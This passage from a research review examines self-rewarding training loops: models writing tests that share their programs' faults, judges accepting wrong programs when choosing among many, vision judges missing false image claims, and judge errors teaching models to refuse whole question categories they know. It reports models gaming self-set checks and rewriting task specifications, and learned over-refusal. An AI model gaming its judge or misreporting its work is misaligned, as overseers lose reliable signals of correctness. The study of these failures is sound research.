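| List | Right reading | Planted misreading | New rule |
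|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10, 12 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4, 7, 9, 12 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The new rule appears to fix the problem completely on lists like the first. In the six-round run, right answers on these lists rose to 88%, but the share of samples that overcounted on lists without the limit rose from 7% to 46%. Overcounting increased in all four runs with independent keys and stayed at 7% or below in the other conditions.

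The training tasks gave the model little reason to prefer the right rule. Both rules give the right answer when the list contains the limit, and only four of the 10,924 "at most" tasks the model wrote under independent keys had a list without it. The filter also checked only final answers. In 11% of the training solutions that the researchers could parse, the model counted a value above the limit and still matched the key. In the first list above, for instance, a model that leaves out the 10 but includes the 12 also gets 3. A third possible cause is the planting, which used only lists that contained the limit. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

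Planting a false belief cannot fully explain the fault, because a similar one appeared with a false belief about remainders that nobody had planted. Trained models often said that the remainder of −90 divided by 9 in Python is 9, when it is 0. One control run also showed some of this fault, so the corrections were not its only cause.

One remedy would be to train on lists without the limit, but when Chauhan and colleagues asked the model to write such tasks, it produced none in 2,061 checkable attempts. It kept the limit in the list and sometimes changed the specification, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". An independent key can correct a misread question, but it is based on the question as the model wrote it. Under the changed wording, "less than" is the right reading, so the key rewards it even though the researchers wanted a different question. The original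 model complied in 27% of its attempts but also made such changes to the wording.

### Tests that share the program's faults

Many coding loops judge programs by running tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output. If the model writes the tests, the expected outputs can contain the same mistakes as its programs, even if nobody planted those mistakes.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five recent models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty program caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. In this report's terms, f, the share of faults the tests missed, was about 0.86 with the program in view and 0.75 without it. Both figures are high partly because the researchers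 kept only faults that most of the official tests missed, but hiding the program still left most of these faults undetected.

*Code-A1* (2026) describes a self-play loop that shows the test writer only the question, not the code, to stop the model from writing trivial tests that its own code will pass. The drawback is that every program then gets the same generic tests, which are less likely to expose its particular bug. *ZeroCoder* (2026) attributes weak self-written tests to training data, which contains far fewer good tests than programs.

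*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 competition problems. Programs passed tests written by the same model up to 40% more often than they passed the official tests. When the model wrote only the inputs and correct programs supplied the expected outputs, the gap was at most 5%. Most of the leniency therefore seems to come from wrong expected outputs that match wrong programs. The models' own tests still caught some of their errors. The models' faulty programs tended to fail the same official tests as one another, whereas people's mistakes varied more.

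Wrong expected outputs also cause false rejections. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write ten tests per problem. On a set of basic Python problems, GPT-4o got 90% of the expected outputs right, and it got every output right on 59% of the problems. If its errors had been independent, that second figure would have been about 34%, so the errors were concentrated on certain problems.

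A model can make its code worse by repairing it based on failures in tests it wrote itself. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 74.4% after one round of repair with its own tests, but rose to 84.1% on the same problems with official tests. On basic problems, a failure on a self-written test was more likely to come from a bad test than from a bad program.

### When passing more tests is a good sign

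Imperfect tests can still be useful if right programs pass more of them than wrong programs do. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, work out when this holds. Let t be the share of tests with the right expected output. A right program passes exactly those tests. Suppose that a wrong program passes a share a of the right tests and a share b of the wrong ones, or a × t + b × (1 − t) in total. The right program passes more tests only if

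t > b / (1 − a + b).

When Hu and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 14.6% of the tests it wrote were right. Let a be the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. If right programs pass every right test and fail every wrong one, they pass more tests than wrong programs on average only when the share of right tests is above b/(1 − a + b). Suppose a is 0.3. If b is 0.1, this threshold is 12.5%, just below 14.6%, so passing more tests is weak evidence that a program is right. If b is 0.2, the threshold is 22%, and wrong programs pass more tests on average than right ones. When the model misreads a problem the same way in its programs and its tests, b rises because wrong programs then pass the wrong tests that share their mistake.

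Hu and colleagues reduce errors in a model's programs and tests by using each to filter the other. The model predicts the output for each input four times, and the method keeps a test only if at least three predictions agree. It then runs sixteen programs against sixteen tests. The model replaces programs that fail every test, rewrites tests that only a few programs pass, and repairs programs that fail a test many others pass. Without official tests or any training, the method raised the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3%. Choosing the program that passed the most tests for each problem solved 33.2% of problems, up from 22.1%.

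This is good evidence that self-written tests contain many errors that cross-checking can remove. But every step relies on agreement, so cross-checking should work best on errors that differ between samples. If all sixteen programs implement "at most" incorrectly, they will all fail a correct test whose list includes the limit. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such a test may have exposed a shared bug, but their procedure later replaces it as uninformative.

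### A loop whose tests improved

*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model's tests can improve as it trains on them. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B for three iterations, in which it wrote both programs and tests. If at least one program passed every test for a problem, the loop treated the passing programs and the tests as correct and trained the model to produce more like them. The researchers also chose tests with varied expected outputs, since a program that always returns "True" would pass any set of tests whose expected output is always "True".

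The untrained model's tests were so poor that using them to choose among several programs lowered accuracy on basic problems from 38.6% to 35.0%. After three training iterations, the share of programs the tests accepted from a fixed set of faulty ones fell from 12.8% to 9.6% on basic problems and from 20.8% to 18.6% on competition problems. Accuracy rose from 38.6% to 41.0% on basic problems and from 18.2% to 27.2% on competition problems. In one example, the model had to give the number of whole minutes in 3,781 seconds as a test's expected output. It gave 3 in the first iteration, 61 in the second and the correct answer, 63, in the third.

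These results support the view that judge and model can improve together, and they count against any claim that self-written tests must amplify errors. But the faulty programs all came from the original model. Lin and colleagues measured how the tests changed against a fixed set of programs, the reverse of Zhou's setup, in which the answers changed and the judge was frozen. The trained model's own faulty programs might pass its new tests more often than the old programs do, which can't be determined from the fixed set alone.

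### Choosing the judge's favourite program

A judge can also grade a program by reading it without running it. Zhou tested this on 120 recent competition problems, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to both write and judge the programs. Hidden tests showed that 30% of the programs were right. The judge accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones, so about 31% of all programs were wrong but accepted. The judge–truth gap was 27.5 points. The model could reason at length, unlike in Zhou's main mathematics runs, so an artificial limit on its reasoning did not cause these errors.

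He then had the model write 16 programs per problem and picked one that the judge accepted, if there was one. Choosing from 16 programs instead of one raised the share of chosen programs that the judge accepted from about 47% to 88%, but the share that were correct rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the two shares therefore grew from 20 points to 59. (The 20-point gap is smaller than 27.5 because this calculation includes programs for which the judge gave no readable verdict.)

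No weights changed in this experiment, so selection alone widened the gap. With 16 programs to choose from, the judge nearly always finds one to accept, but this improves the result only if some of the programs are right and the judge can tell them from the wrong ones. When all 16 are wrong, selection can only replace a wrong program the judge rejected with a wrong one it accepted. Across all problems, the judge accepted right programs about twice as often as wrong ones. Some of that difference may come from telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help the judge choose between programs for the same problem.

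Yuan's loop similarly trains the model to imitate its highest-graded response. Because of this selection, the training examples can contain more errors that the judge accepted than the model's ordinary output does, even before training begins.

An 8-billion-parameter judge from the same family, grading the same programs, still left a gap of 38 points when choosing among 16 programs. Answer-first judging narrowed that gap but widened the gap for the smaller judge, because the smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong. The wording of the grading instructions mattered even more for a Llama judge. On the same programs, the gap was 72 points under lenient instructions and −11 points under strict ones, because the judge then accepted so few programs.

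## Images: what happens when the judge misreads the picture

An interpreter can determine what a program returns, but there is no equivalent check for pictures, so a loop that trains on images often relies on the model's own reading of them. A vision-language model is a language model with an added image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. When such a model judges a description, it has what it can extract from the picture and what the description states, which is already in words. If the description is fluent and its reasoning is coherent, the judge may fail to detect that the picture contradicts it.

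*When Models Judge Themselves* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from geometry. A square with 9-foot sides has a four-sided figure inside it, whose corners divide each side into segments of 3 and 6 feet. The inner figure is a tilted square with an area of 45 square feet. The model treated it as an upright square with sides of 9 − 3 = 6 feet and answered 36. The arithmetic is correct, but an upright 6-foot square would not touch all four sides of the larger one. The model still answered 36 after training, because most of its samples agreed on a wrong answer and its judge scored that answer fairly highly.

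### False descriptions with sound reasoning

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that fail to mark down a response whose claims about the image are false. They call this *perceptual judgment bias*. To isolate it, they took correct responses to questions about images and had a model write two altered versions of each. One changed a visible detail, such as the colour, number or position of objects, but kept the reasoning intact. The other also damaged the reasoning.

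Judges preferred the correct response more than 80% of the time when the other response had errors in both its visual claims and its reasoning. When only the visual claims were wrong, their accuracy dropped by more than 10%. They had evidently been using the bad reasoning to help identify the wrong response, so a test that mixes both kinds of error makes a judge look better at reading pictures than it is.

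Park and colleagues then asked each judge directly about the altered detail. Their answers separate judges that misread the picture from those that read it correctly but still did not prefer the correct response.

| Judge | Preferred the correct response | Failed, and misread the picture | Failed, but read the picture correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
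| Flex-Judge after training on altered responses | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

In more than half of their failures, the two ordinary judges had answered the direct question correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the split matches the earlier distinction between a judge that lacks an ability and one swayed by the response. Answer-first judging, with the judge reporting the relevant detail before reading the response, could help with the second problem but not with a judge that misreads the picture. The table also understates the risk to a loop that grades responses one at a time, since a judge can prefer the correct response and still give the false one a passing grade.

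The trained judge in the last row learned from about 3,000 sets of responses. It earned the full reward for ranking the correct response first, the one with false visual claims second and the doubly damaged one last. The correct responses came from an existing dataset and the researchers' alterations determined the ranking, so this supervision came from outside the judge. Its benefit may be narrow. On a broad benchmark, training on pairs of altered responses raised the correlation with human scores from 0.404 to 0.458, but ordinary preference pairs had already raised it to 0.454.

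### Did the judge ignore the change or fail to see it?

Another common test keeps the text fixed and edits the image so that a false claim becomes true. A judge that uses the image should then change its verdict. Researchers usually take a low score on this test to mean that the judge ignores the image. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) object in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that the judge may not have detected the edit. If someone redraws a bar in a chart slightly taller and the judge can't detect the difference, it will repeat its verdict even though it used the image.

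Their argument compares two quantities. Let π₁ be the chance that the judge reads a detail correctly in the original image, and π₂ the same chance after the edit. If the verdict depends only on whether the judge's reading matches the claim, the verdict follows the edit with probability π₂. The *grounding score* subtracts a correction n, the rate at which verdicts change when an edit leaves the content alone:

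grounding score = π₂ − n.

The judge's performance on the original image supplies π₁. It equals the *detection rate*, which is how often the judge scores a correct response above one with a false visual claim. Hence

π₁ − π₂ = detection rate − grounding score − n.

An auditor can measure everything on the right, and so can work out how much of a low grounding score comes from edits the judge missed.

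Khanbayov and Kurban audited nine judges on four datasets, 36 combinations in all. In six of them, the grounding score was below 0.20, low enough for an auditor to reject the judge, yet the judge detected false claims more often than it could have without seeing the image. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge followed only about 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

In Khanbayov and Kurban's most striking case, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every false claim on a set of science questions but had a grounding score of zero. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the set contained only 22 questions. They also found that turning the judge's scores into yes-or-no verdicts on this set could hide changes in the scores, so the judge may have responded to some of the edits. In a separate test, they varied the size of edits to charts. They expected larger edits to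 change more verdicts, but found no such trend for three of the four judges they tested.

The objection doesn't undermine Park and colleagues' main result, because they changed the response and kept the image the same, the kind of test Khanbayov and Kurban recommend. It also doesn't make a training loop any safer. A false description that the judge accepts gets the same reward whether the judge ignored the picture or couldn't see the detail, though the cause matters for choosing a remedy.

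A loop also depends on which response the judge picks, and neither measure predicted the judge's choice well. When judges chose among several candidate answers about charts, they picked a visually wrong one between 11% and 71% of the time. The judge with the second-highest average grounding score picked a visually wrong answer 42% of the time.

### A loop in which invented objects became rarer

The most detailed results by iteration come from Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an openly available vision-language model, on about 13,000 images and prompts, which they reused in every iteration. The model writes several candidate responses sentence by sentence, and each sentence s receives the reward

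R(s) = λ × relevance(s) + (1 − λ) × P(s).

P(s) is the probability that the model itself assigns to the sentence. The relevance score comes from CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image. The score's weight, λ, is normally 0.9. The responses with the highest and lowest total rewards become a preference pair for DPO.

The model captioned 500 photographs, and hallucination was measured by counting the captions that mentioned an object not in the picture. This count, known as CHAIR, was not used in the reward.

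| Iteration | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 48.8% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 19.0% | 27.4% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 28.0% |

The larger model's captions grew longer, so shorter captions can't explain its improvement. The smaller model improved much more, and its captions became about 8% shorter, which might explain a little of its improvement.

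Zhou and colleagues also ran a version closer to Yuan's original loop, without the relevance score. The model compared two of its own responses and chose the one it judged to fit the image better and contain fewer errors. The share of captions with invented objects fell to 24.0% for the smaller model and 37.0% for the larger one, compared with 21.0% and 28.0% after three iterations with the relevance score. Self-judgement alone achieved about nine tenths of the reduction achieved with the score in the smaller model and just over half in the larger one. This is evidence that a self-judging loop need not amplify perceptual errors. However, both models did worse on a test of open-ended questions about images, where the version with the relevance score improved. The paper gives no results by iteration for the version without the score, so hallucinations could have fallen at first and then started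 to rise.

Giving the relevance score more weight (a higher λ) greatly reduced invented objects. After three iterations, the smaller model invented objects in 21.0% of captions at λ = 0.9, 28.2% at 0.5 and 40.8% at 0.1. One would expect this, because a lower λ makes the reward depend more on the model's own probabilities, which favor whatever it was already likely to write. But the relevance score was not enough by itself. The smaller model's average score over all the benchmarks rose from 66.6 to 67.5 with the relevance score alone, to 68.5 with its own probabilities alone and to 72.4 with both.

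The relevance score is only partly independent as an outside check, because CLIP's image encoder matches the one in LLaVA. If that encoder loses a detail, the model and its check may both miss it. The score is also a single number for a whole sentence, so it can't show which claim is false, and a sentence that names the right objects but miscounts them may score almost as well as a true one. CHAIR has a similar limitation. It checks which objects a caption mentions but ignores their colour, number and position, which are the details that Park and colleagues altered. The loop could have made the model worse at those details without changing the figures in the table.

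An object detector with a different encoder would be a more independent check. It could also count and locate objects, but it would be little help in determining what a person in the picture is doing or what a chart means. Checking each claim separately would cover more, provided that the facts come from something other than the judge.

Finally, CHAIR counts errors in the captions, not the judge's verdicts on them. The number of captions with invented objects clearly fell, so q fell for this type of error. But f is unknown, and the judge may have accepted a larger share of the captions that still had invented objects.

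### Agreement about a picture

*EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) removes every outside score from the reward. One copy of the model writes a question about an unlabelled image, and another answers it five times. An answer given in a share p of the five attempts receives a reward of p^0.7, minus a small penalty for length. Five identical misreadings of a chart therefore receive the same reward as five correct readings.

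The copy that writes the questions gets the highest reward when the answers disagree moderately. With the published settings, its reward is about 0.99 if the answers split three, one and one, but 0.04 if all five agree. This keeps the questions from becoming trivial, but it also steers training towards questions on which the most common answer has weak support and is probably wrong more often.

Even so, accuracy rose on all eight labelled benchmarks after 6,000 training steps, from 84.0% to 86.7% on charts and by 0.6 to 2.1 points on the others. Because the benchmark labels came from outside the loop, these gains show that training helped more than it harmed on those questions. The main results give accuracy only before and after training and include no test of hallucination, so they do not show how many of the rewarded answers were misreadings.

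Wu and colleagues' training loop combines agreement among samples with a judge's score. The model answers each question eight times, and each solution's starting reward is the share of samples with the same final answer. A frozen copy of the original model then scores the solution for its answer, its reasoning and its use of the picture, and this score raises or lowers the reward within narrow limits. Because the judge is frozen, it cannot become more lenient during training, but it also cannot learn to catch errors it missed at the start.

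With the published settings, the judge multiplies the reward by a factor between about 0.94 and 1.03, and these limits matter more than the paper suggests. Among eight answers, the closest vote short of a tie is four to three, which gives the leading answer a third more reward before the judge's factor is applied. The judge can therefore break ties and favour the better-reasoned of two solutions with the same answer, but it cannot overturn a lead. If 36 led the vote in the tilted-square example, solutions with the right answer would have earned less than those with 36, even with a judge that detected the mistake.

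Training the model on geometry problems raised its average accuracy on five labelled benchmarks of picture-based mathematics and logic from 34.6% to 37.9%. Training on majority votes alone reached 35.4%, and reinforcement learning with true answers reached 37.7%. None of these benchmarks measures hallucination.

Wu and colleagues also checked how often the judge's favourite answer was the most frequent one, using geometry problems with known answers.

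| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's favourite was also the most frequent answer | 41.2% | 73.8% |
| Most frequent answer was right | 36.3% | 48.6% |
| Judge's favourite was right | 40.2% | 50.3% |

The paper presents the growing agreement as a sign that the model's answers had moved towards better reasoning. But agreement rose by 33 points, while the accuracy of the most frequent answer rose by only 12. After training, the two signals agreed on 73.8% of problems but could both have been right on at most 48.6%, so they agreed on the same wrong answer on at least a quarter of all problems. The possible range for this share is 5% to 32% before training and 25% to 37% after. Shared errors therefore probably became more common, but the ranges overlap, so this is not certain. The figures also don't show how many of these errors came from misread diagrams and how many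 from faulty geometry.

### Answering from the description alone

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checks the description separately from the answer. In the first pass, the model receives the image and the question, describes the image, reasons, and answers. In the second pass, the same model receives the question and its own description but no image, and answers again. If the second answer is right, the description earns a reward, since it seems to contain everything needed to answer the question.

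Both rewards compare the model's answer with a labelled answer key. The first checks the answer the model gives from the image, and the second checks the answer it gives from the description. The method is "self-rewarding" only in the sense that the model reads its own description. Because that reading is scored against the key, the model cannot earn a reward merely by approving of its own work.

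A false description can still pass. If the question is how many chairs are in a room, a description with the right number of chairs but the wrong colours will lead to the right answer. A description can also simply state the answer, or the model may be able to answer the question from general knowledge. On yes-or-no questions, a guess is right half the time. Conversely, a true and complete description fails if the model cannot reason from it to the answer.

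The extra reward had modest effects. On HallusionBench, a test of visual hallucinations and illusions with labelled yes-or-no answers, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 51.7% to 68.9%. But it reached 66.6% when trained on the same data with a reward for final answers alone.

Li and colleagues also measured how often a model took a shortcut, meaning that it gave the right answer after a description that a separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not use to derive that answer. Averaged over the seven benchmarks they list, the second-pass reward lowered the shortcut rate from 9.1% to 8.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model and left it at 8.7% for a larger model. The paper's own averages are higher and show small improvements for both models. On a collection of real-world photographs, the second-pass reward raised the larger model's shortcut rate from 10.8% to 13.4%.

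### More right answers, weaker grounding

A reward for correct answers can leave perception unsupervised even when every answer is graded correctly. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems for 400 steps of GRPO. Half the reward depended on matching the correct answer and half on using the required format. The model did not grade its own answers, so this was not a self-rewarding loop.

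The perception test uses 600 pairs of coordinate plots. Both plots in a pair come with the same question about a named point, but they differ in one visual fact that changes the correct answer. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the plots would give the same answer twice and score zero.

| | Accuracy on geometry problems | Pairs of plots answered correctly |
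|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| After 400 steps, first run | 43.6% | 40.7% |
| After 400 steps, second run | 45.3% | 41.3% |

The score on the plots rose slightly at first but was below its starting level from step 200 on. Accuracy on the geometry problems more than doubled, so the usual benchmark did not show the loss.

A second experiment suggests why this can happen. Ye and colleagues replaced every training image with a plain grey canvas and kept the questions. After 100 steps, the model had gained about half as much accuracy on real test images as one trained with the pictures. At 7 billion parameters, it had gained nearly four fifths as much. Much of the gain from the reward evidently did not depend on the content of the training images.

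Three models trained on grey canvases also stopped answering many of the same pairs of plots correctly, and they usually gave the same wrong answers as one another. Unrelated errors would not match this way. At least one model trained on real images gave most of those wrong answers too, so the grey canvases alone don't explain them.

The loss is not inevitable, since a 7-billion-parameter model became slightly better at the plots in an ordinary training run with real images. Ye and colleagues also built tasks that require the model to find a point in the plot, for example by asking for the x-coordinate of the lowest point without naming it. With the same kind of reward, accuracy on new and more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. When they added a caption that gave away the answer, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds.

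A self-judging loop would share the weakness of an answer-only reward, and its judge could accept wrong final answers as well.

### An experiment that would count accepted misreadings

None of these studies tracked how many false visual claims a model's judge accepted over repeated rounds of self-judgement. Zhou and colleagues counted invented objects at each iteration, but not how often the judge accepted them. Wu and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the true answers, but only before and after training, and their judge never changed. In the robot round by Huang and colleagues, the loop's judge accepted a third of the failed attempts, but this is the rate at only one point in time.

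Computer-drawn scenes would make the missing count possible, because the program that draws them records every object, colour, number and position. A model would describe the scenes, grade its own descriptions with the picture in view, train on the grades and repeat. After each iteration, the researchers would split the model's descriptions of new scenes into single claims and check each one against the program's record. They could then report the share of descriptions with a false claim and the share of those that the judge accepted, separately for objects, colours, numbers and positions. They would also need to count the claims per description, because a model can avoid errors by becoming vague.

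Whenever the judge accepted a false claim, the researchers would also ask it directly about that detail, as Park and colleagues did. A frozen copy of the first judge would grade every iteration's descriptions too, as in the mathematics experiments. A comparison run would take its rewards from the program's record, and the researchers would use a smaller set of human-labeled photographs to test whether the results hold outside simple drawings.

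Another run could separate the two causes of perceptual judgment bias by having the judge write down what it sees in the image before it reads the description. Accepted errors should then grow more slowly if they grow mainly because descriptions bias the judge. If they grow at the same rate, the likelier cause is that the model cannot see the details, and changing the reading order will not help.

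## Does a judge's error spread from single answers to whole kinds of question?

A loop trains a model on only a small share of the questions users will later ask, so the harm from a wrong verdict depends largely on whether the error spreads to other questions. Yue and Vance measured this spread in 814 training runs on trivia questions.

They trained two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to give a short answer or reply "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the grader was more likely than not to accept. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, about five passes, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The test used about 750 other questions.

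The graders included an answer key, Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five reference-free judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each of the five estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and Yue and Vance set the threshold for accepting it. At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5 9B judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tested stricter thresholds, up to one at which a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers.

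A judge this strict must reject some right answers, and its blind spots determine which ones. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, its false rejection rate m is at least 1 − A/ρ. On one question set, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepted 35% of its answers had to reject at least 58% of the right ones.

### Wrong answers memorised one at a time

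To test whether accepted errors spread, Yue and Vance compared how often a judge and other judges accepted wrong answers from a model the first judge had trained. The judge that trained the model accepted them more often than the others did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only 3 points on new ones, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

They also built a grader whose errors followed no pattern. It accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all possible wrong answers. After the models were trained, its false acceptance rate f was 83% to 85% for their answers to training questions, but still only 35% to 36% for their answers to new questions.

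Memorisation depended on repetition. With the number of training steps held constant, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 points when the model was trained on a question a second time, and by 24 to 28 points by the fifth time. A loop that reuses its prompts in every iteration therefore gives the model more chances to memorise the errors its judge accepts.

Zhang's experiment with weak software tests supports the same conclusion. Models trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than models trained on the much larger set of extra tests.

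However, the 9% figure covers only errors specific to one judge, because the comparison subtracts any error that the other judges also accept. When Yue and Vance compared the judges with graders that erred at random, the carry-over was 26%. That figure is more relevant to a self-rewarding loop, where errors that judges share do as much harm as errors specific to one.

The form of an answer also carried over, since a model can use the same form whatever the question. When a grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In the most extreme case, from additional runs with smaller models, a model trained without the drift penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. Errors that a judge accepts can therefore spread widely if they don't depend on the question.

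### Capitals of former states

Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it replied "I don't know". To find out how far the error spread, Yue and Vance asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in the training questions. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to give 98% of those 187 former-state capitals, but only 1% of the present-day ones.

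The training set contained 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a 96% chance of being correct, because its threshold was about 98%.

With four different judges at this level of strictness, Llama refused to name 89% to 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Qwen model refused 53% to 82%. Strictness alone explains part of this. Yue and Vance also used the answer key but rejected right answers at random, so that the models said "I don't know" about as often overall. Llama still refused 50% and Qwen 19%.

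The researchers removed the judge from the loop to establish that the verdicts caused the rest. They copied one judge's rejections onto the training questions, set the verdicts on the 12 correct former-state answers by hand, and left everything else unchanged.

| Former-state answers rejected, out of 12 | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | New former-state capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
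| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections differed widely, at 9% and 54%. A second version is more convincing because the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did, which kept general caution low. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them. All three runs with rejections ended with far higher refusal rates than any run without them.

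This fits Wilson and colleagues' theory of coherent errors, since all 12 rejections push the model towards refusing the same kind of question.

### How a model can go further than its judge

One strict judge rejected 84% of the capitals that Llama had named correctly for former states and 46% of those for present-day states. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. Training had turned a moderate difference in the judge's verdicts into an almost complete separation between the two kinds of question. Across the four strict judges, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Qwen refused 31% to 58% of them, though its overall refusal rate usually stayed below the judge's rejection rate.

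The reward explains part of this. Suppose a model can recognise a question about a former state but cannot predict which answers its judge will accept. If the judge accepts 16% of those answers, answering earns 0.16 on average and "I don't know" earns 0.5, so the model gets the most reward by refusing every such question. If the judge accepts 54% of answers about present-day states, the model gets the most reward by answering every question about them. Training can therefore remove a judge's errors from a kind of question when they affect a minority of it, and spread them to the whole kind when they affect a majority. But the reward cannot explain everything, because Llama refused 85% of the questions about capitals after the grader had rejected only 4 of the 12 capitals.

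When Yue and Vance prevented the models from producing the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 95% of the former-state capitals it had refused, and Qwen for 90%. Training had changed whether the models answered more than it had changed their ability to answer correctly. This may depend on the drift penalty, since accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39% in two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty.

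### Why the averages hid the loss

The 12 correct answers about former states make up only 1.6% of the training questions, so a model could lose the whole category with its overall accuracy barely changing. The judges also shifted refusals from one kind of question to another without adding to the total. Models trained with strict judges refused to give 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models that had received random rejections and said "I don't know" equally often. A developer who monitored only accuracy and abstention would have seen no difference. A majority vote of five judges also lost the category of former states.

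Yue and Vance found a second such category, questions that ask which country a place is in. The models trained with the judges refused 83% of new questions that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples, compared with 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

Even an answer key can have this effect. On NQ-open, one of the three question collections, the key compares wording and rejected 37% to 39% of the correct answers. These false rejections fell on all kinds of question, and the models learned to refuse in general. Four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

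### The untrained model's vote as the grader

Yue and Vance then tried a grader that used no labels or separate judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 samples gave the same answer, it became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows scores on new questions, where 100 means every answer is right and "I don't know" earns 50.

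| Model and question collection | Untrained | Own vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 65.3 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 63.3 | 65.9 | 69.3 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 50.7 | 57.7 | 55.1 |
| Llama, PopQA | 80.7 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 78.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 61.1 | 60.9 | 59.8 |

On average, the vote scored only 0.2 points below the answer key, even though the table leaves out the four Qwen runs that collapsed with the key. But the NQ-open key is faulty, which makes the vote look better by comparison. On the other two collections, the vote scored an average of 1.2 points below the key.

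Most of that shortfall comes from Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model was overconfident. The vote rewarded answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples, though only 47% of them were right. Requiring 27 agreeing samples removed the shortfall, but a developer would need some labelled questions to know that.

The vote also preserved most of the former-state capitals. Qwen refused 9% of those it had known, and Llama refused 11%. Under a stricter vote that required all 32 samples to agree, the refusals rose to 24% for Qwen and 59% for Llama, because the models were less sure of these answers than of present-day capitals.

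Training on their own votes improved the models' scores mainly by teaching them when to abstain, and it corrected few false beliefs. On new questions where at least 20 of the untrained model's samples had agreed on a wrong answer, the trained models still answered wrongly 66% of the time, refused 32% of the time and answered correctly 3% of the time. Training with the answer key corrected only 5% of these errors. The evidence suggests that such confident errors persist through training.

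These results support self-reward from a frozen source, as do Shafayat and colleagues' stable runs with stored votes. A vote that changes with the model can collapse to a single answer. In a majority-vote run by Ye and colleagues, a small Qwen model ended up answering "1" to nearly every mathematics problem, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Yue and Vance's study shows that a frozen vote can work, but it does not compare one with a vote that changes during training.

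### Would accepted errors spread in the same way?

The judge errors that made the models fail on a whole category of question were false rejections. These make a model less useful but do not add to undetected error, q × f. The judges were also separate models that stayed fixed throughout training, and no run repeated the process with an updated judge. The study therefore does not show whether a self-rewarding loop would spread a few accepted errors to a whole kind of question.

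False acceptances may have spread less than false rejections because they were less tied to kinds of question. At the strictest setting, a judge's false rejections clustered on particular questions much more than its false acceptances did. A direct test found no reliable difference in how far the two types of error spread, so how the errors cluster may matter more than whether the judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects.

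There is also some evidence that accepting wrong answers in training can make models more willing to guess. On NQ-open, where strict judges still accepted enough wrong answers to test this, the models answered more of the new questions on which only their own judge would have accepted a wrong answer. They did not repeat the specific wrong answers from training.

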